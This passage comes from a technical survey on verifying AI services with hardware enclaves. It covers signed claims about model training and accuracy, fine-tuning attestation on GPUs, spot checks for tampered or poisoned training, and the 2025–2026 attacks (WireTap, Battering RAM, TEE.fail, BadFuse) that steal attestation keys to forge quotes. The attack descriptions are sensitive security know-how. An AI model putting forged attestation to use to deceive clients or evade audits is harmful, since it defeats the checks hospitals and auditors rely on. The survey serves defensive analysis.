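This partly answers the objection that clients can't meaningfully attest a closed service. But the policy only controls where data goes. Liu and colleagues state that it doesn't guarantee a correct computation, so a summary that gives the wrong dose would still comply. Their prototype handles C programs in SGX enclaves, so it could check the software around a language model but not computation on a GPU.

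### Signed claims about models

Developers often publish a *model card*, a short document that describes a model's training and test results. Readers have to take the developer's word for it. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, run a measuring script inside an SGX enclave and sign its results. Their scripts can support claims that

- a dataset has a certain make-up, such as its ratio of men to women,
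- a model came from particular training data and settings,
- a model reached a certain accuracy, fairness or robustness score on a particular test set, or
- a particular model gave a certain answer to a certain input.

Each quote covers hashes of the script's inputs and outputs, so the company can keep the model and data secret. The verifier has a list that links each script's measurement to the claims its quotes can support. A quote from a script approved for accuracy tests therefore can't support a claim about training data. Someone still has to review the scripts to write this list, but a short script is easier to review than a whole AI service.

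For datasets, training and accuracy tests, measuring and signing added at most about 2% to the running time. The overhead was proportionally much larger for single answers, because the models were small and some answered in under a millisecond, while producing a quote took 23 to 32 ms. It is faster to attest a signing key once and use it to sign each answer. Duddu and colleagues give the overhead of this method as 0.17 to 1.17%, but they seem to have printed ratios as percentages. For the smallest model, the extra work took 0.88 ms on top of 0.75 ms, which is 117%, so the correct range is 17 to 117%. For the larger models, most of the extra time was spent rehashing the model for every answer, which a long-running service could presumably avoid.

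Tinfoil (2026), a commercial service that hosts models in enclaves, publishes a commitment to a model's weights and lets clients verify on each request that the server is using those weights. This check would expose a provider that substituted a cheaper model.

### A fine-tuning claim from start to finish

Laminator's enclaves can't run large language models at a practical speed. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, move the method to a TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Suppose the AI company wants to prove that it made its summarising model by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a public model, on 52,000 approved examples:

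1. Someone requests the operation and supplies a challenge, such as a timestamp, to show when it took place.
2. The host saves the request and the input files to disk. The virtual machine reads the model and settings into protected memory and hashes them there, so the host can't change them afterwards.
3. The virtual machine obtains the GPU's attestation and opens an encrypted session with it.
4. It fine-tunes the model on the GPU, hashing each training example as it reads it.
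5. It hashes the finished model.
6. It puts the operation, the challenge and the hashes into the caller-chosen data, and obtains a quote.
7. A verifier checks the quote, the virtual machine's measurement and the GPU's evidence. It then compares the hashes with those of the public model and the approved examples.

Step 4 is awkward because large datasets often stay on the host's disk, and training reads them in random order. An ordinary hash of the examples would depend on that order. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a *multiset hash*, which multiplies the examples' hashes together modulo a large prime. Using 11 as the prime, three examples with hashes 3, 5 and 7 give

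3 × 5 × 7 = 105 = 6 (modulo 11)

in any order. If the host altered the second example and its hash became 4, the result would be 84, or 7 modulo 11. Each hash also covers the example's position in the dataset, so the host can't swap two examples unnoticed. The method works only if the program reads every example exactly once.

Real multiset hashes use a 2,048-bit prime and take about 2.3 to 2.6 ms per record. Fine-tuning Llama takes 311 ms per record, so the added hashing time hardly matters. It matters much more when a program only counts something in each record.

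| Operation | Without the claim | With the claim | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 52,000 examples | 258 min | 262 min | 1.4% |
| Testing it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| A chat session of 50 prompts | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
| A claim for only one prompt | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| Calculating a statistic for 74 million text records | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |

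All these tests ran in confidential mode, so the increases exclude the time the enclave itself adds. The paper reports an overhead below 11% for common operations, but it divides the added time by the new total, while the table divides it by the original time.

In *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* (2026), Asokan points out that developers usually process a dataset before training on it, which changes its hash, so a claim about the original data doesn't connect to a claim about the trained model. The publisher of a dataset is also unlikely to have provided a multiset hash. The system therefore has two linking claims, one that the processed data came from the original and one that two kinds of hash describe the same data.

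Chantasantitam and colleagues proved the protocol's security in Tamarin, a tool similar to ProVerif, but they treated the virtual machine and GPU as one trusted unit. Their prototype also uses only one GPU, while developers train the largest models on many.

### Spot checks after the event

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that limit by leaving the main computation outside the enclave. With its system, AFTUNE, the provider fine-tunes or runs its proprietary model on ordinary GPUs. During the computation, the provider saves intermediate results and commits to them by sending the client their hashes. The client later chooses parts of the computation, and an enclave on the provider's side repeats them and compares the results without revealing the model's weights to the client.

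A part, or block, covers a few of the model's layers for a few training steps, which is small enough for a CPU enclave. If the provider tampered with *k* blocks and the client checks a random fraction π of them, the chance of catching it is about

1 − (1 − π)^k

The provider has to commit before it knows which blocks the client will choose. If it skipped a quarter of the training steps, checking 5% of the blocks would catch it 87% of the time. A provider that altered a tenth of the model's parameters at one step might change only one block, and checking half of all blocks would catch it only 50% of the time. Clients can improve their odds by checking the blocks most likely to be targeted. Checking 10% of the blocks that receive training data finds a typical poisoning attack 98% of the time, compared with 36% when the client checks 20% of all blocks at random.

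Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with blocks of four layers and eight steps took 21% longer and produced 146 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 examples. Each check took about 48 seconds in the enclave, plus up to 15 seconds of preparation.

Different processors round differently, so the check has to allow small discrepancies in the results. For inference in a common 16-bit number format, Jin and colleagues found that some malicious changes were no larger than the normal discrepancies, so the check could miss them. A provider would struggle to compute such changes while a user waits for an answer, but Jin and colleagues don't count this as a guarantee. They recommend using at least 32-bit numbers, which take twice the memory.

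For the hospital, AFTUNE could show that the company had used the agreed model, but it wouldn't keep the notes private, because the provider's ordinary machines handle them unencrypted. A nurse might also act on a false summary before anyone checked it. With an enclave, the tablet can refuse to send a note if attestation fails.

### Accurate claims about the wrong property

A measuring script can have bugs, like any measured program. In an example from Duddu and colleagues, a script trains a model with differential privacy, and a valid quote doesn't show that the script applies the method correctly.

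A correct script can also measure the wrong thing. One of Laminator's fairness measures is demographic parity, the difference between two groups in how often the model gives a certain result. Suppose a model flags 20 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women for urgent care. The difference is zero, so the model counts as perfectly fair by this measure, even if all 20 flagged men need urgent care and none of the 20 flagged women do. Laminator can run other fairness measures, but somebody has to know which one suits the decision.

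A company could also test its model on ten datasets and publish only the best result, and the quote would still be valid. For claims about single answers, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that verifiers issue nonces that expire, or accept only claims about whole chat sessions. Neither measure would reveal unpublished accuracy tests. If the company had trained its model on the test questions, the accuracy claim would still be true, and the hashes of the training and test datasets wouldn't show that they overlap.

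A secret test would make that harder. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose running safety tests in enclaves that protect both the model and the test data, even if the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The hospital could test the company's model on its own notes this way, without showing the company the notes or seeing the model's weights. It would still have to choose notes that include the mistakes it fears most, such as a wrong dose.

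## What happens when an attestation authority fails

Every design described so far relies on at least one *attestation authority*, a party the client trusts to confirm that an enclave is sound. Chip makers, verifier services, coordinators and key issuers can all have this role. If one fails, the damage depends mainly on whether the attacker can read data from before the failure and whether one compromised machine exposes the others. Researchers have recently shown that outsiders can steal attestation keys cheaply.

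### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In September and October 2025, two research groups published three attacks that need physical access to a server. All three use an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and its memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a software-only attack on older AMD processors.

| Attack | Processors | Access and cost | What the researchers obtained |
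|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Physical; under $1,000 and 45 minutes | A key that signs false SGX quotes |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Physical; under €50 | On Intel, access to protected memory; on AMD, a genuine report for a virtual machine with a backdoor |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with the newer DDR5 memory | Physical; under $1,000 and about 15 minutes | On Intel, the processor's certified key; on AMD, signing keys from a program in an enclave |
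| BadFuse, May 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan | Control of the host's software and firmware | The secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys |

The Hacker News (2025) quotes the WireTap researchers as saying that a stolen key lets any hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware". On 22 October, Keysight (2025) noted that WireTap and Battering RAM did not directly apply to DDR5 memory or TDX, but TEE.fail, which followed six days later, applied to both. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes equipment built from second-hand parts, although earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000.

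Intel and AMD say their enclaves were never meant to withstand these physical attacks. Intel (2025) declined to issue a CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM, and in *TEE.fail* (2025) it takes the same position on that later attack. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Intel offers an optional integrity mode on its newest server processors that can help against attacks like Battering RAM, which tamper with memory, but WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory.

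A software update can't remove the underlying weakness. Server processors always produce the same ciphertext when they encrypt the same data at the same address, and Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change this on existing chips.

BadFuse is different because it defeats a protection that AMD does promise. AMD's attestation keys depend on a root seed in the chip and on the firmware version. In simplified form, the seed for version *v* comes from hashing the root seed 255 − *v* times:

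seed(*v*) = H^(255 − *v*)(root seed)

Firmware at version 6 can hash its seed to get the seed for version 5, but it can't reverse the hash to get the seed for version 7. Breaking old firmware should therefore not help an attacker imitate patched firmware. Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from an EPYC Milan processor, the first generation with SEV-SNP, which let them forge attestation reports for any firmware version. The attack requires control of the host and its firmware, which a cloud provider's administrators can have without physical access to the machine.

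AMD replied that it saw no need for action, because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed. This reply seems inadequate. AMD had responded to the earlier flaw by saying that clients could recognise unpatched firmware from its attestation report, but BadFuse lets an unpatched machine pass as a patched one.

Another software attack threatens data more than attestation. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which a malicious host used a side channel to infer sensitive data from TDX virtual machines. Intel says software inside the virtual machine can prevent this by following Intel's guidelines.

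### What a forged quote can obtain

A quote signed with a stolen key can meet all six of the verifier's conditions. The certificate chain is genuine, and the key isn't on a revocation list because nobody has reported the theft. If the stolen key came from a fully patched machine, the patch level passes too. The attacker can fill in the other values, including the expected measurement and the tablet's nonce. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an article by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes a forged TDX quote with meaningless measurements that still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

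The attacker could buy one server, extract its key and use the key to present an ordinary computer as an enclave, all without touching any of the AI company's 50 machines. The attacker would still have to get tablets to connect to that computer, perhaps by diverting their traffic or bribing someone who runs the load balancer.

Attesting the GPU doesn't solve this problem, because the link between a GPU and its machine depends on the CPU's attestation. Chuang and colleagues, who had already defeated the CPU's attestation, presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They also passed NVIDIA's checks while running a language model's chat interface without any enclave protection.

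In a data-centric scheme, an attacker who presents a forged quote receives a real decryption key. The WireTap researchers demonstrated this on a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX enclaves to keep data private. They used a forged quote to join the network and received the seed from which it derives its keys. Chuang and colleagues later obtained the network's master key by extracting a private key from one node's enclave, without forging a quote.

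LATTEO would have the same problem. If its coordinator accepted a forged aggregator, the attacker would receive the group's shared attribute key without breaking into any of the real machines.

### Comparing the designs

The table shows what an attacker could read after compromising each party. "Old" means data that clients encrypted before the compromise and that the attacker has copied. A dash means the design has no separate party in that role.

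| Compromised party | Direct attestation | Excalibur | LATTEO | Bellerophon | Google's key service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip or TPM maker | New notes sent to fake machines | Old and new data, if a certifier accepts the fake TPM | Old and new requests | Old and new packages for every machine | Uploads with unexpired keys, and new ones |
| One machine's key | New notes sent to a fake machine | Old and new data that its attributes open | Old and new requests to its whole group | Its current packages, and any redirected to it | Uploads whose policy lists the program it imitates, until their keys expire |
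| Verifier service | New notes | – | – | – | – |
| Monitor, coordinator, load balancer or KMS | – | All old and new data | Old and new requests to its group | Packages sent through the load balancer | Uploads with unexpired keys, and new ones |
| Issuer of attribute keys | – | The monitor has this role | All old and new requests | – | – |
| Certifier, or whoever approves software | New notes | Old and new data that the false attributes open | The provider has this role | – | New uploads |
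| Log | New notes, if the operator also runs bad software | – | – | – | New uploads, if the operator also publishes a bad policy |

Direct attestation protects old data best, because TLS has forward secrecy and basic attribute-based encryption (ABE) doesn't. With direct attestation, an attacker with a forged quote can read only the notes that tablets later send to the fake machine.

Google's service falls between the two. If its keys last 30 days, as in an example from Daly and colleagues, a forged program could open about a month of stored uploads. The service's limits on repeated use would no longer help, because the attacker could keep the decrypted data. An attacker could also imitate the key service and give devices the attacker's own public key, which would expose new uploads.

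Bellerophon protects well against outsiders who own a genuine processor, because their servers can't get a key without the cloud provider's confirmation. But it is more exposed to its chip maker than the other designs are.

In Google's design, someone who approves a bad program can't use it on older uploads, because the policies for those uploads don't list it. A false certificate in Excalibur can open old data as well as new.

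### Revocation, patches and short-lived keys

A patch works well against a firmware flaw if the old firmware can't produce the new attestation key. It doesn't work against the physical attacks, since an attacker could extract the new key the same way. On EPYC Milan, it no longer works against anyone who has the chip's root seed.

Revocation works once someone discovers that a key was stolen. The chip maker may never find out about forged quotes, though, because verifiers can check quotes without contacting it. A cautious verifier could refuse all Milan processors, but it would then reject many uncompromised machines.

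Short-lived keys mainly protect old data. If LATTEO used the daily attribute keys described earlier, an attacker who forged an aggregator on Friday would get Friday's key but not the keys from earlier days. On Saturday the attacker could forge another quote and get that day's key, so new data would stay exposed until somebody revoked the stolen attestation key.

### Splitting the authority

If 50 machines share one decryption key and each has a 1% chance of compromise, the chance that at least one exposes the key is

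1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40%

Threshold cryptography splits the key instead, using the same kind of secret sharing as ABE. If five services each hold a share and any three can decrypt together, an attacker must compromise three of them. If each service has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least three are compromised is about 1 in 100,000.

This calculation assumes that the services fail independently. If all five accept the same kind of quote, an attacker could use a single forged quote to get decryption help from all of them. The services would need to check different kinds of evidence, such as a quote at one and an auditor's record of the machine at another.

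Multi-authority attribute-based encryption (ABE) could split the hospital's policy between a software issuer and a location issuer. The software issuer would accept the forged quote, but the location issuer would refuse to give an attribute key to a machine its auditor had never seen. The split wouldn't help if the location issuer relied on the same quote.

Adding operators doesn't always improve security. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that when several operators run the same calculation, one honest operator can expose a wrong answer, but any operator that has the full secret can leak it. Multi-party computation avoids this by letting the operators calculate on shares of the data, but according to the article, it adds delay and network traffic and reduces throughput. For a language model that must answer while a nurse waits, splitting only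 the decryption key is more realistic than splitting the whole calculation.

Trust in logs is easier to split. If tablets required every release to appear in two independently run logs, one dishonest log couldn't hide a release by itself. This would make cheating easier to detect, but it wouldn't stop a forged quote that contained the measurement of an approved release.

### Proof that a machine is in a guarded building

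Since the physical attacks need access to a machine, clients could accept only machines that a trusted organisation controls. In *TEE Anchor*, the organisation signs a certificate for each processor's permanent identifier. A verifier checks the quote as usual, then looks for a certificate that matches the processor's identifier. A forged quote still has the identifier of the machine whose key the attacker stole, because the chip maker's certificate links that key to the identifier. If the organisation hasn't signed a certificate for that machine, the verifier rejects the quote.

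The extra check took 5.2 ms on TDX, 36% more than ordinary verification alone. With SGX and a remote verifier it took 5.5 ms, an increase of 4.5%. The organisation can also revoke its own certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

Several other schemes provide similar evidence:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Covers only SGX and TDX |
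| AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key | A cloud provider registered with AMD | Covers only SEV-SNP, and seems closed to other organisations |
| *Proof of Cloud* | The cloud provider, through a TPM | Adds 0.3 to 0.55 seconds and depends on the TPM's security |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project | Several independent organisations | Members inspect machines and vote on additions |

According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Microsoft and Amazon sign evidence that a machine is in their cloud, but Google's ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP machines had no such signature when the article appeared. The author could run Google's published firmware in a basement and get a quote that looked as if it came from Google's data centre. Google was reportedly working on a fix.

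Every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks either already required more than a valid quote for admission or began to require it.

None of these schemes can verify that the guards do their job. KU Leuven, where some of the Battering RAM researchers work, warns that maintenance staff or a government agency could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. Proof of location also doesn't help against BadFuse if the attacker is one of the provider's administrators, because the machine is in the approved building.

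### Clients that audit the server

*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) uses clients to check the server. Its system protects a form of federated learning in which the noise added in each round depends on earlier rounds. A dishonest server could return its enclave to an older state, repeat a round with different clients and compare the results to uncover the noise. It could also fill a round with fake clients.

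In each round, the enclave produces a proof of its current state, and a random group of clients checks it. The enclave combines the clients' updates only after this group approves. For example, if a tenth of all clients work for the attacker and eight randomly chosen auditors must approve, the chance that all eight are dishonest is 0.1⁸, or 1 in 100 million. Takagi and Hasegawa give the same figure to illustrate how small their system's chance of failure can be.

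Google's key service prevents similar rollbacks with a cluster of enclaves, but the cluster may not recover if most of them fail at once. Takagi and Hasegawa's scheme needs only one server, which can resume after a crash. Clients do a small, fixed amount of extra work, but enough of them have to be online during training. The scheme therefore suits the hospital's wound classifier better than it suits tablets that upload once and disconnect.

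Auditing protects against rollback but not against a compromised chip, because clients use remote attestation to check the proofs. A server with a stolen attestation key could sign false proofs outside any enclave.

### Whether trust has only moved

Critics argue that attestation moves trust from the host to a few large companies. Enclaves were supposed to spare clients from having to trust the cloud provider, yet the main defence against the physical attacks is to choose a provider that guards its machines well. One reader of the Ritual developer's article asked whether its message was simply to trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The developer replied that clients need these companies to protect the hardware, and acknowledged that relying on so few of them is a drawback.

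The article also describes how a government could defeat an enclave by ordering a cloud provider to cooperate and a chip maker to hand over its keys. It acknowledges that it is speculating that Intel and AMD keep the necessary keys. Its example is the national security letter, a secret demand for records that the US government issued more than 11,000 times in 2023. Those letters cover records about customers, not the content of their data, so a government would probably need a different kind of order. The client might never hear about that order either.

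Defenders see value in dividing trust, even among large companies. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that enclaves let different parties run a chip, secure it and control the data. *Mind the Gap*, a post from the developers of the *Proof of Cloud* design, proposes requiring evidence from both the chip maker and the data centre operator. An outsider with a forged quote would then also need the operator's signature.

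Public commitments restrict the operator further. With Google's key service, an operator that wanted to copy uploads would have to announce the copying program in a public policy or attack its own hardware. In a guarded data centre, a physical attack requires bringing in equipment and involving several people, any of whom might reveal it.

Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google, takes a middle position. As quoted in the article, Glaze thinks it is a mistake to treat the host as wholly untrusted and sees confidential computing as a way to make forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive.

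The defenders' argument is convincing as long as the operator can't forge quotes. An operator that can forge them can run any program while presenting the measurement of a logged one, and outsiders who check the log will find nothing wrong. BadFuse is more worrying than the physical attacks because an administrator could carry it out remotely. The hospital could refuse to release notes to Milan processors, but it would have to take AMD's word that newer chips protect their seeds better. Shen and Qin point out that AMD publishes no documentation on how it protects the seeds.
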